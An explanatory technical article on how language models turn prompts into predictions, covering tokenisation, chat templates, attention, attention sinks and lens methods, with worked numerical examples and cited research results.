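# How a language model processes a prompt, and why prompting can elicit behaviour it was not explicitly trained for

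## What is a prompt, and what does it mean that a behaviour was not trained?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. A prompt is the text a user supplies, such as a question, an instruction, half a sentence or a list of worked examples, and the model continues it piece by piece. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a report, add two numbers or sort complaints into categories the user has just made up. Between these uses, only the text and what the model computes from it change. For many of these tasks, nobody assembled training examples, so the model's success at them needs explaining.

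### A function from text to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, each with an ID number. In mathematical terms a language model is the function

p(next token | all earlier tokens)

where the bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, illustrate it with the opening "So long and thanks for". A good model gives "all" a high probability here and "wasn't" a very low one. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Question answering needs no extra machinery. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the token "Charles" is very probable, and once "Charles" stands in the text, so is "Darwin".

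Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). The network compares vectors largely through the dot product, which multiplies their entries pair by pair and adds up the results. For example, (2, 1)·(3, 1) = 6 + 1 = 7, and (2, 1)·(−1, 2) = −2 + 2 = 0. For vectors of similar length, a large positive value means that they point in similar directions, and zero means that they are at right angles.

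At the end of the computation stands one raw score, or logit, for every token on the list. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of this with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their total, about 7.5, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A forward pass is one complete run from the input tokens to the output probabilities.

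What the function computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. Pretraining sets them. The training program runs the model over existing text and checks, at every position, how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln p("all" | "So long and thanks for") = −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82 nats

A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 nats. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, a method called gradient descent, and repeats this over a large amount of text (300 billion tokens for GPT-3). The loss formula is the same for every token and has no term for translation or arithmetic.

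Pretraining produces a base model. Developers usually then post-train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, pairs of responses with one marked as better, and problems whose answers a program can check. The chat assistants that most people know are post-trained models. A post-trained model may well have been trained on explicit requests to summarise, for example, so base models give clearer evidence of whether prompting can elicit behaviour that was not explicitly trained.

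After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A prompt changes only the context and the intermediate values that the network computes from it, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Researchers call it in-context learning when the prompt alone changes how well a model performs a task. The word "learning" is slightly loose here, because the model retains nothing from the examples once they are removed from the prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights through further training on chosen examples, and the change persists.

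### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Until about 2019, the usual way to get a program to do a language task was to train it on thousands of labelled examples. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed an alternative in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They argued that a system that performs many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), and that ordinary language can express the task. An instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version form a single sequence of tokens. The translation loss is then the next-token loss counted only on the French tokens, so a model with the lowest possible next-token loss would also have the lowest possible translation loss. The argument does not show whether real training gets close to that minimum.

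OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on about eight million web documents. To get a summary of a news article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after it, short for "too long; didn't read", which often introduces a summary online. The summaries scored an average of 21.4 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 15.0 without the hint. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so the hint had a large effect on behaviour, but the summaries were still poor. GPT-2 did better on questions about a given passage, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. On a set of factual questions with no passage, it got 4.1% right.

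A year later came GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it without changing any of them. They used three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt holds an instruction and the test input, meaning the new case for the model to answer. A one-shot prompt adds a demonstration, which is a worked input with its output, and a few-shot prompt typically held 10 to 100 of these. Some of the scores:

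| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, % correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| English to French (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA, % correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word (% correct) | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards (% correct) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

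The effect of demonstrations varies across the rows. They help modestly on trivia, where the answer has to come from the weights anyway. They account for most of the model's success in turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession", but do not help it restore reversed words. On LAMBADA, the score is lower with one demonstration than with none or several. The prompts with demonstrations used a fill-in-the-blank layout that the zero-shot prompt lacked, and Brown and colleagues suspect that one example was too little to make the pattern recognisable. GPT-3 stayed at chance (49.4%) on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even with 32 demonstrations.

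Before considering other explanations for GPT-3's test scores, we need to check whether it had seen the answers in training. It was trained on a large part of the public web, which contains many test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlap, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter, and scored the model again on the rest. The check flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed. They had enough doubt about the results on two benchmarks to mark them with an asterisk. The remaining items may have happened to be easier, which could hide the effect of leaked answers, but leaks seem to explain only a small part of the scores.

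*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) stated the puzzle in a form that is still used: GPT-3 could perform tasks "it was not explicitly trained on", while the much smaller GPT-2 mostly could not. Those models' scores are now outdated, but prompting has become the ordinary way to use a language model, and users typically write a plain instruction with no examples. Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook counts the arrival of prompting as one of three great turning points since the field began.

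### Three meanings of "not explicitly trained for"

The phrase covers three situations that have little in common, and an explanation that works for one of them may be useless for another.

Sometimes a task appears in the training text without being a labelled objective. Translation in GPT-2 is the clearest case. The team had filtered out pages in other languages, and a language detector later found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. But some of the English pages contained sentences that quote a French phrase and then explain it, often after words like "which translates as". On those sentences, the next-token loss was also a loss on translation. GPT-2 reached 11.5 BLEU from French into English and 5 from English into French, though the second score is slightly worse than that of replacing words one by one using a bilingual word list. "Not trained" here means only that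 nobody had picked out the translation sentences and labelled them. The same is true of question-and-answer lists and articles printed with their summaries.

In other cases the task is a new combination of familiar parts. With demonstrations, GPT-3 solved 80.2% of 2,000 random addition problems with numbers of up to three digits. There are a million such problems if order counts. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the test problems in two common written forms and found 17. The search would have missed other forms, such as sums laid out in columns. But many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a faulty procedure than a gap in a memorised table. Adding digits, carrying and answering questions in words are all common on the web, whereas most of these particular sums are probably absent from it. GPT-3 could combine familiar parts only within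 narrow limits, though. It solved 21.3% of problems like 9*(7+5), which have two operations on single digits.

The remaining case is an arbitrary mapping, which the training text cannot have contained because somebody invented it afterwards. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the made-up word "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using it. The model wrote about a Gigamuru that an uncle had given as a present and that the speaker loved to play at home. Writing a sentence around a definition is a familiar exercise, so only the link between word and meaning was new. A stricter test uses invented labels. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether "dax" will mark sentences about sport and "wug" sentences about food, or the reverse, then labels some examples and asks the model to label a new sentence. The model cannot have learned the answer in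 training, however much text it was trained on. Training may have given it a general ability to learn such pairings from the text in front of it, since glossaries, map legends and contracts with defined terms all require this. Experiments with random or reversed labels use the same idea.

Most real prompts mix these cases. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum, from recognising a task already met in training to acquiring a skill entirely from the prompt. They placed translation near the first end and guessed that unscrambling words and using nonsense words lay near the other. They argued that GPT-3 appeared to learn the unscrambling tasks on the spot, because it could rarely do them zero-shot and improved greatly with examples. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a zero-shot score can also be low when the instruction leaves the required format unclear, a handicap that the same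 paper acknowledges for zero-shot tests in general. Scores should rise with the number of demonstrations whether these teach a task or only identify one that the model can already perform. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test mappings that training cannot have supplied or examine what happens inside the network.

### The candidate explanations

In a review of statistical and machine-learning methods that adapt to context, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe the mechanisms of in-context learning as not fully understood. Researchers have put forward five main ideas:

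- Certain attention heads, which are units that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, find places in the prompt that resemble the present one and copy what came next there.
- The forward pass carries out a computation on the demonstrations that amounts to a few steps of gradient descent, the method that training itself uses.
- A prompt has the same effect on the network's output as some particular change to its weights would have.
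- The model has absorbed a great range of tasks, topics and authors from its training text, and its predictions shift with the prompt as a statistician's would with evidence about which of them is at hand.
- The ability grows out of regularities in the training text, among them three that *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions in its survey of earlier work: items come in bursts, a few concepts are very common while most are rare, and examples of the same class differ from one another.

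## How does the text of a prompt become numbers?

The network operates on vectors and never receives the letters of a prompt. Before the forward pass, a separate program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its numeric ID. The network then looks up a vector for each ID. Some odd failures of language models come from these two steps.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. BPE began as a compression method in 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words missing from its training data, such as names and long German compounds.

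One of their toy corpora contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The starting vocabulary is the ten letters in these words. The program counts every pair of neighbours: "l" comes before "o" seven times, for instance, and "w" before "e" eight times. The pairs "e" + "s" and "s" + "t" lead with nine each. The program takes the first of them, writes "es" as one token wherever it occurs, and counts again. Without the end-of-word symbol that Sennrich and colleagues add, the first four merges are:

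| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |

To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. The word "lowest" does not occur in the corpus. The first two merges turn l-o-w-e-s-t into l-o-w-est, and the other two produce low-est. If the letters have IDs 0 to 9 and the merged tokens 10 to 13, the network receives "lowest" as the numbers 13 and 11.

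Real tokenisers use many thousands of merges. Most current models have tokenisers that start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can encode any script or emoji. Before merging, fixed rules split the text into pieces, often at spaces and punctuation, and merges happen only within a piece. A space usually goes with the word after it, so " low" and "low" can be different tokens.

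OpenAI's two open-weight models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 196,608 for a Japanese model whose tokenizer uses a different algorithm, Unigram. The Chinese model Qwen3.8 uses 248,077, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.8 token covers 4.35 bytes of English on average, or about four letters, so splitting the same text into single bytes would make the sequence about four times as long.

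### How a chat becomes one sequence

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single list of IDs. A template joins the messages with special tokens, which are reserved IDs that mark where a message starts and ends. The template for gpt-oss, which OpenAI (2025) documents in a guide for developers, uses 200006 for the start of a message, 200008 for the start of its content and 200007 for its end. Suppose that a company has told the model to answer in riddles and a user asks for a sum. With the special tokens as numbers, the rest as text and line breaks left out, the prompt is:

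200006 system 200008 You are ChatGPT … 200007 200006 developer 200008 # Instructions Always respond in riddles 200007 200006 user 200008 What is 2 + 2? 200007 200006 assistant

The "developer" part is what most people call the system prompt. The sequence stops after the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. If it ignores the riddles and answers "2 + 2 = 4.", its answer is the tokens 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. Token 17 is "2", 659 is a plus sign with a space before it, and 220 is a single space.

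The system prompt therefore enters the model the same way as all other text, and the same weights process it. Any special authority it has comes from training. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages, when instructions conflict. Older models in Google's Gemma series had no system role, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* told developers to put an instruction such as "Only reply like a pirate" at the top of the user's first message. Gemma 4 has a system role, which Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* shows as the usual turn marker followed by the word "system".

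Models also have to learn where a turn ends, and they sometimes seem to get this wrong. A forum post from July 2026, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a user sending Claude Opus 5 only the words "see the below" and a dash. The model wrote the missing text itself and, when asked about it, insisted that the user had sent it. The poster guesses that Claude was behaving like a base model and completing an unfinished prompt. The replies fit this explanation, but nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the model to check.

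### From IDs to vectors

The first weights used to process a prompt form a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In gpt-oss, it has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers each. For ID 17, the token "2", the program copies row 17. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps and updates for each token position. The row is the same whether the "2" came from the system prompt or the user.

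The table holds 201,088 × 2,880 ≈ 579 million weights. A second matrix of the same size turns the final vectors into logits, bringing the total to 1.16 billion, the figure on OpenAI's model card. The matrices are this large because the vocabulary is large. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) compares older models with about seven billion weights and counts 545 million in each of Qwen2.5's two matrices, against 131 million in each of LLaMA's and Mistral's, whose vocabularies have only 32,000 tokens.

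### Marking the order of tokens

The rows contain nothing about order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would call up nearly the same vectors, so the network needs another signal of position. The most common one is rotary position encoding, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. Rotary encoding acts inside attention, the step that moves information between positions. In attention, the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one measures how well they match. Rotary encoding rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position before the network computes the dot product.

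In two dimensions, turning (x, y) by an angle a gives

(x cos a − y sin a, x sin a + y cos a)

Suppose the angle is 30° per position, and the query and the key both start as (1, 0). A query at position 5 turns by 150° and becomes (−0.87, 0.5). A key at position 3 turns by 90° and becomes (0, 1). Their dot product is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If ten more tokens come before both, the query at position 15 becomes (0, 1), the key at position 13 becomes (0.87, 0.5), and the dot product is still 0.5. The dot product would be 0.87 at a distance of one position and 0 at a distance of three.

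The general rule, which *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) writes out, is

(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

where Rₘ is the rotation for position m. The match depends on what the two vectors contain and on the distance between them, but not on where in the text the pair stands. An operation such as "look at the token just before this one" can therefore work anywhere in a prompt.

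A single pair of numbers turning 30° per position would be ambiguous because its angles repeat every 12 tokens. Real models split each query and key into many pairs that turn at different speeds. Pair number ℓ, counting from zero, turns by b^(−2ℓ/d) radians per position, where d is the length of the vector and b is a constant. Qwen2.5 sets b to 1,000,000, so its fastest pair turns by one radian (57°) per token and its slowest by one or two millionths of a radian. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slow pairs distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones.

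### Letters and digits

The network receives one ID for a whole chunk of a word, so it can identify the letters in that chunk only if it learned the spelling in training. This is the usual explanation for why models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a failure that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as lasting "until recently". It may also partly explain why GPT-3 could not restore reversed words.

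In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion weights how many characters a string has. With no demonstrations and reasoning mode off, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that form a single token and 46.2% of those that take six or more. With reasoning on, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer, so this doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation. The paper's comparison of English words with random strings of the same length is a better test. Random letters match few merges, so their tokens are shorter (1.9 characters on average, against 3.2) and the model has less spelling to recall for each one. Across all the tasks and models, 172 of 197 comparisons showed no significant difference. Random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25, which is hard to explain by familiarity because English words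 are the more familiar strings.

Tokenisation only partly explains these errors, because counting is itself hard for these models. In *CharBench* (2025), a set of letter tasks on which models averaged 50.3%, counting errors were more closely related to how many times a letter occurred than to how the tokeniser split the word. The easy questions are now nearly solved. With four demonstrations, the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 got 95.8% of string lengths right. But none of the models that Larni and colleagues tested scored above 6.75% when asked for the characters between two numbered positions in a text of a few hundred words.

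The way a tokeniser splits numbers can also affect a model's arithmetic. GPT-3's tokeniser gave some three-digit numbers their own token and split others, depending on how common they were. The tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut every long number into groups of three from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested March 2023 versions of both models on additions with numbers of seven to nine digits, with and without commas. The commas forced the groups to start from the right (8, 302, 080). With them, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well. Separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, so the extra tokens did not cause the improvement.

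GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than either number, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. In such sums, groups of digits counted from the left no longer line up. Here, 830 and 352 are in units of ten thousand, but the answer's first group, 118, is in units of a hundred thousand. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was not. Singh and Strouse infer that the model was following some procedure, since vaguely recalling similar sums would be unlikely to produce such regular errors.

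They also found that the gap was smaller in larger models, and that a model could close most of it by first rewriting the problem with commas. Developers still split numbers in different ways. Qwen3.8 and LLM-jp-4 use one token per digit, while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash puts up to three digits in a token. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, includes a rule that groups digits from the right.

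### Prompts that end in the wrong place

A space at the end of a prompt can also make a base model's output worse. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example in which a model completes a proverb correctly, but continues with something else when the prompt ends with a space. In the training text, the space before a word was usually part of that word's token, so a lone space followed by the rest of the word was rare.

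*SuperBPE* (2025) explains the effect with a model trained on equal numbers of the strings AA, AB and BB. The model's tokeniser has a single token for AB, so the token B never followed the token A in training. After the prompt "A", the next character should be A or B with equal probability, but the model assigns all the probability to A.

A space at the end of a prompt is sometimes harmless. In gpt-oss, the space before a digit is a separate token (the 220 above), so a prompt ending in "2 + 2 = " is split into tokens just as it would be in running text. But Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, studied prompts that end with a complete word but in the middle of a token, which happens at up to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese. Leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when the prompt ended at a token boundary,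 a difference of roughly 7 nats. Exact corrections exist, including the method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025). Chat models avoid the problem at the end of a user's message because a special token always separates the message from the reply.

### Under-trained tokens

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) points out that developers usually train the tokeniser separately from the model and on less text. A string can be common enough in the tokeniser's data to get its own token but hardly appear in the model's data, so its row in the embedding matrix gets little useful training. Merging can also leave a token unused. Sennrich and colleagues noted in 2015 that "safeguar" never occurred by itself in their data once the last merge had produced "safeguard".

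In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and give the length of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one test on 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) to 19.5% (the older Mistral-7B) of tokens. This is a broad definition of a faulty token, since 15% to 29% of the failures were on length alone. But faulty tokens can affect a model's answers. Asked about "fortawesome", a single token, one model described a game about building forts. When the name was written as "fort awesome", it correctly described an icon library.

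Tang and colleagues then replaced the faulty ID with several other IDs that spell the same string, without changing the text or the weights. This repaired 85.1% of the faulty tokens on average, so in most cases the models could handle the string and the only problem was the token. The researchers cite reports of similar problems in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though the Opus report is the one about "see the below", which looks more like a missed turn boundary than a badly trained token.

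## What do the layers of the network do with the prompt?

The embedding matrix gives "bank" the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan". The layers that follow add information from the context to that vector. A transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

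### One layer, step by step

A layer receives the residual stream h, which has one vector for each position, and adds to it twice. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the steps as

a = Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = h + a

m = MLP(Norm(h′))

next h = h′ + m

Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the entries by the square root of their average square, then multiplies each by a learned weight. For (3, 4), the average square is 12.5 and its square root is 3.54, so the vector becomes (0.85, 1.13) before it is multiplied by the learned weights.

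The attention part of a layer consists of many heads that work side by side, and a large model can have thousands in total. Each head has three weight matrices of its own. From the normalised vector xᵢ at position i, it computes a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The query and key determine which positions match, and the value is the content that a position passes on. The score between the current position i and another position j is

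score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and without the division one position would often take nearly all the weight. In models with rotary encoding, the network turns the query and key before this step. The causal mask then removes every position after i by setting its score to minus infinity. Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

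outputᵢ = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × vⱼ

Suppose that a prompt consists of the three tokens "drank a cup" and that a head with d = 4 is computing its output at "cup". The dot products of its query with the keys of "drank", "a" and "cup" are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three values are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the output is

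0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 4) + 0.090 × (2, 2) = (2.84, 1.16)

Most of this comes from "drank". Another matrix converts the outputs of all the heads to the width of the residual stream, and the network adds the result to the vector at "cup".

The MLP has no access to other positions. It computes

MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where f replaces negative numbers with zero or, in smoother versions, with something close to it. The first matrix makes the vector longer and the second brings it back to its old length. In an introduction to transformers, Lockwood gives the example of a 60-layer model that goes from 6,144 numbers to 28,672 and back. Each of the 28,672 hidden units works like a condition. A unit with input weights (1, −1) has the value 1.5 for the vector (2, 0.5), and adds 1.5 times its own output vector to the stream. For (0.5, 2) it gets −1.5, which f turns into zero, so it adds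 nothing.

After the last of L layers, the vector at a position is its embedding plus everything that the layers have added:

final h = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

The model then converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Later layers can use whatever earlier ones have added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by adding the opposite. Such cancelling seems to be common. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half add vectors that point partly against the existing stream, while those in the second half mostly strengthen it.

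### How earlier tokens affect later ones

A layer's computation at one position doesn't depend on that layer's output at any other position, so the network can process all the positions of a prompt in parallel. A ten-thousand-token prompt goes through the same number of layers in sequence as a ten-token prompt, but it takes more computation because attention compares every position with all those before it. The model can't process new tokens in parallel, because it has to pick each one before it can process the next.

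Because of the causal mask, the vectors for a document don't depend on a question that comes after it. If the question comes first, the document's vectors can include information from it. Likewise, the vectors for the first demonstration in a few-shot prompt don't depend on how many demonstrations follow, so any comparison between demonstrations has to happen at the later ones or at the test input.

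Attention is also the only way the rest of the prompt can affect the last position. Later positions, including those of generated tokens, use only the keys and values of earlier ones, which never change once computed. The program that runs the model stores these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache. For each new token, it computes one new query, key and value per head and compares the query with the stored keys. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for every token and would get the same result, apart from rounding.

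The cache can be very large. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 64-layer model whose cache takes 64 KiB per token, or about 69 gigabytes for a context of 1,048,576 tokens. Only 16 of its layers use ordinary attention, and if all 64 did, the cache would be four times as large. Providers also reuse caches between requests that begin with the same text. Kimi (2026) charges $3.00 per million prompt tokens for Kimi K3 but $0.30 per million for those it has already processed, and reports that over 90% of prompt tokens in coding work are charged at the lower price.

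### The attention sink

An attention head's softmax weights always sum to one, so the head can't give every position zero weight, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. In most models the spare weight goes to the first token, usually a special token that marks the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went to the first token on a typical prompt.

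Weight on the first token adds little to the output if that token has a small value vector. If a start token with a score of 5 and the value (0, 0) is placed before "drank a cup", the exponential of its score is 148.4, so it takes 93% of the weight, and the output at "cup" shrinks from (2.84, 1.16) to (0.20, 0.08). Barbero and colleagues describe a head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it most of the weight, and the apostrophe's value vector is large. Otherwise the weight goes to the start token, which has the smallest value vector, and the head adds almost nothing.

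The causal mask helps explain why the sink forms at the first position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that all later positions have access to that token, while its vector never takes in anything from them. Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they stop the positions from mixing so much that their vectors become alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text given to Gemma, the change spread much further through the other positions without the start token than with it. But Gemma was always trained with a start token, so some of the difference may come from running it in an unfamiliar condition.

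Models come to depend on the sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount how early attempts to save memory by dropping the oldest tokens from the cache made predictions much worse, and how keeping just the first four of those tokens fixed the problem. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named the effect, also trained a small model with a dedicated sink token, and keeping that one token instead of the first four was enough to prevent the problem.

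A model doesn't need a sink if its heads have another way to add nothing. One way is to multiply each head's output by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input. Rizwan and colleagues cite an experiment in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion weights, but they could not reproduce the effect in models with about a million weights.

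*BOS Summary* (2026), in its review of work on models that process both text and images, mentions that some researchers believe sinks also hold information. A start token in the first position cannot hold anything about the prompt, because its vector is the same for every prompt. It could only supply a constant that heads add in larger or smaller amounts. Whether or not sinks hold information, a large attention weight is poor evidence that a token matters to the answer, because the token's contribution also depends on the size of its value vector.

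### Current variants

Most current models change this design somewhere, usually to save memory or computation. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts this or a close relative in 96 of 138 catalogued models. A mixture of experts replaces the MLP with many smaller ones and picks a few for each token (16 of 896 in Kimi K3). Hybrid models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent or linear ones. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the output at a position is the sum of (q · kⱼ)vⱼ over the positions so far, which equals

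(sum of vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The part in brackets is a matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The model can update it at each token without storing every key and value, though older content becomes harder to recover exactly as more is added. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 use a refined version in which old entries fade. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the other 24 use ordinary attention over the whole text, and in K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 update, they select at most 2,048 positions for each query. K3 also replaces the plain running sum of the residual stream. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how K3's layers form eight blocks and take a weighted mixture of the results of earlier blocks. In a hybrid model like this, part of the prompt's effect passes through the fixed-size matrices instead of cached keys and values. The open models in the experiments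 below are older and use softmax attention in every layer.

### Reading predictions from the middle of the network

The logit lens is a simple way to examine the intermediate vectors. It takes the residual stream after layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U Norm(h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that normally turns the final vectors into logits. The method leaves out everything the remaining layers would have added.

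Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, applied the lens to short family stories that stop before the last word. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model has to supply the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael. In every model, words for relatives took most of the probability at a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and in almost all of them that share fell again in the last few layers. For the hardest stories, which chain ten relations, the lens gave the right answer up to 50% of the time in the middle of Phi-4-Reasoning, against 10% at the end, where the most probable token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect that this post-trained model did poorly partly because they left out its chat template. The right answer could still be recovered from the vectors in the middle layers, so a wrong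 output does not prove that a model failed to compute the right one.

The lens is unreliable for some models, because early layers may represent the same information in a different form from the one that W_U fits. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They proposed a correction, the tuned lens, which applies a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ before the usual steps:

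prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The model's own weights stay fixed.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% at the end. The paper concludes that models begin with statistical guesses and then refine them. But some of the guessing may come from the lens, because a lens trained to match the final predictions will favour common tokens when the vector contains little information about those predictions.

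Their next experiment did not use the lens. They gave the model prompts with four demonstrations, either exam questions with the answers A to D or film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". While the model was processing an exam question, they replaced the vector at the last position in one layer with the vector from a film review, a technique called activation patching. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they did it in a later layer, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". By that layer, the vector at the last position determined which answers were possible, even though the exam question was still present at the other positions.

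### Stages across depth

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring layers in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token, except when the change affected the first layer, or in some models the last. This result is easier to explain if the layers all add to a common sum than if each carries out one indispensable step.

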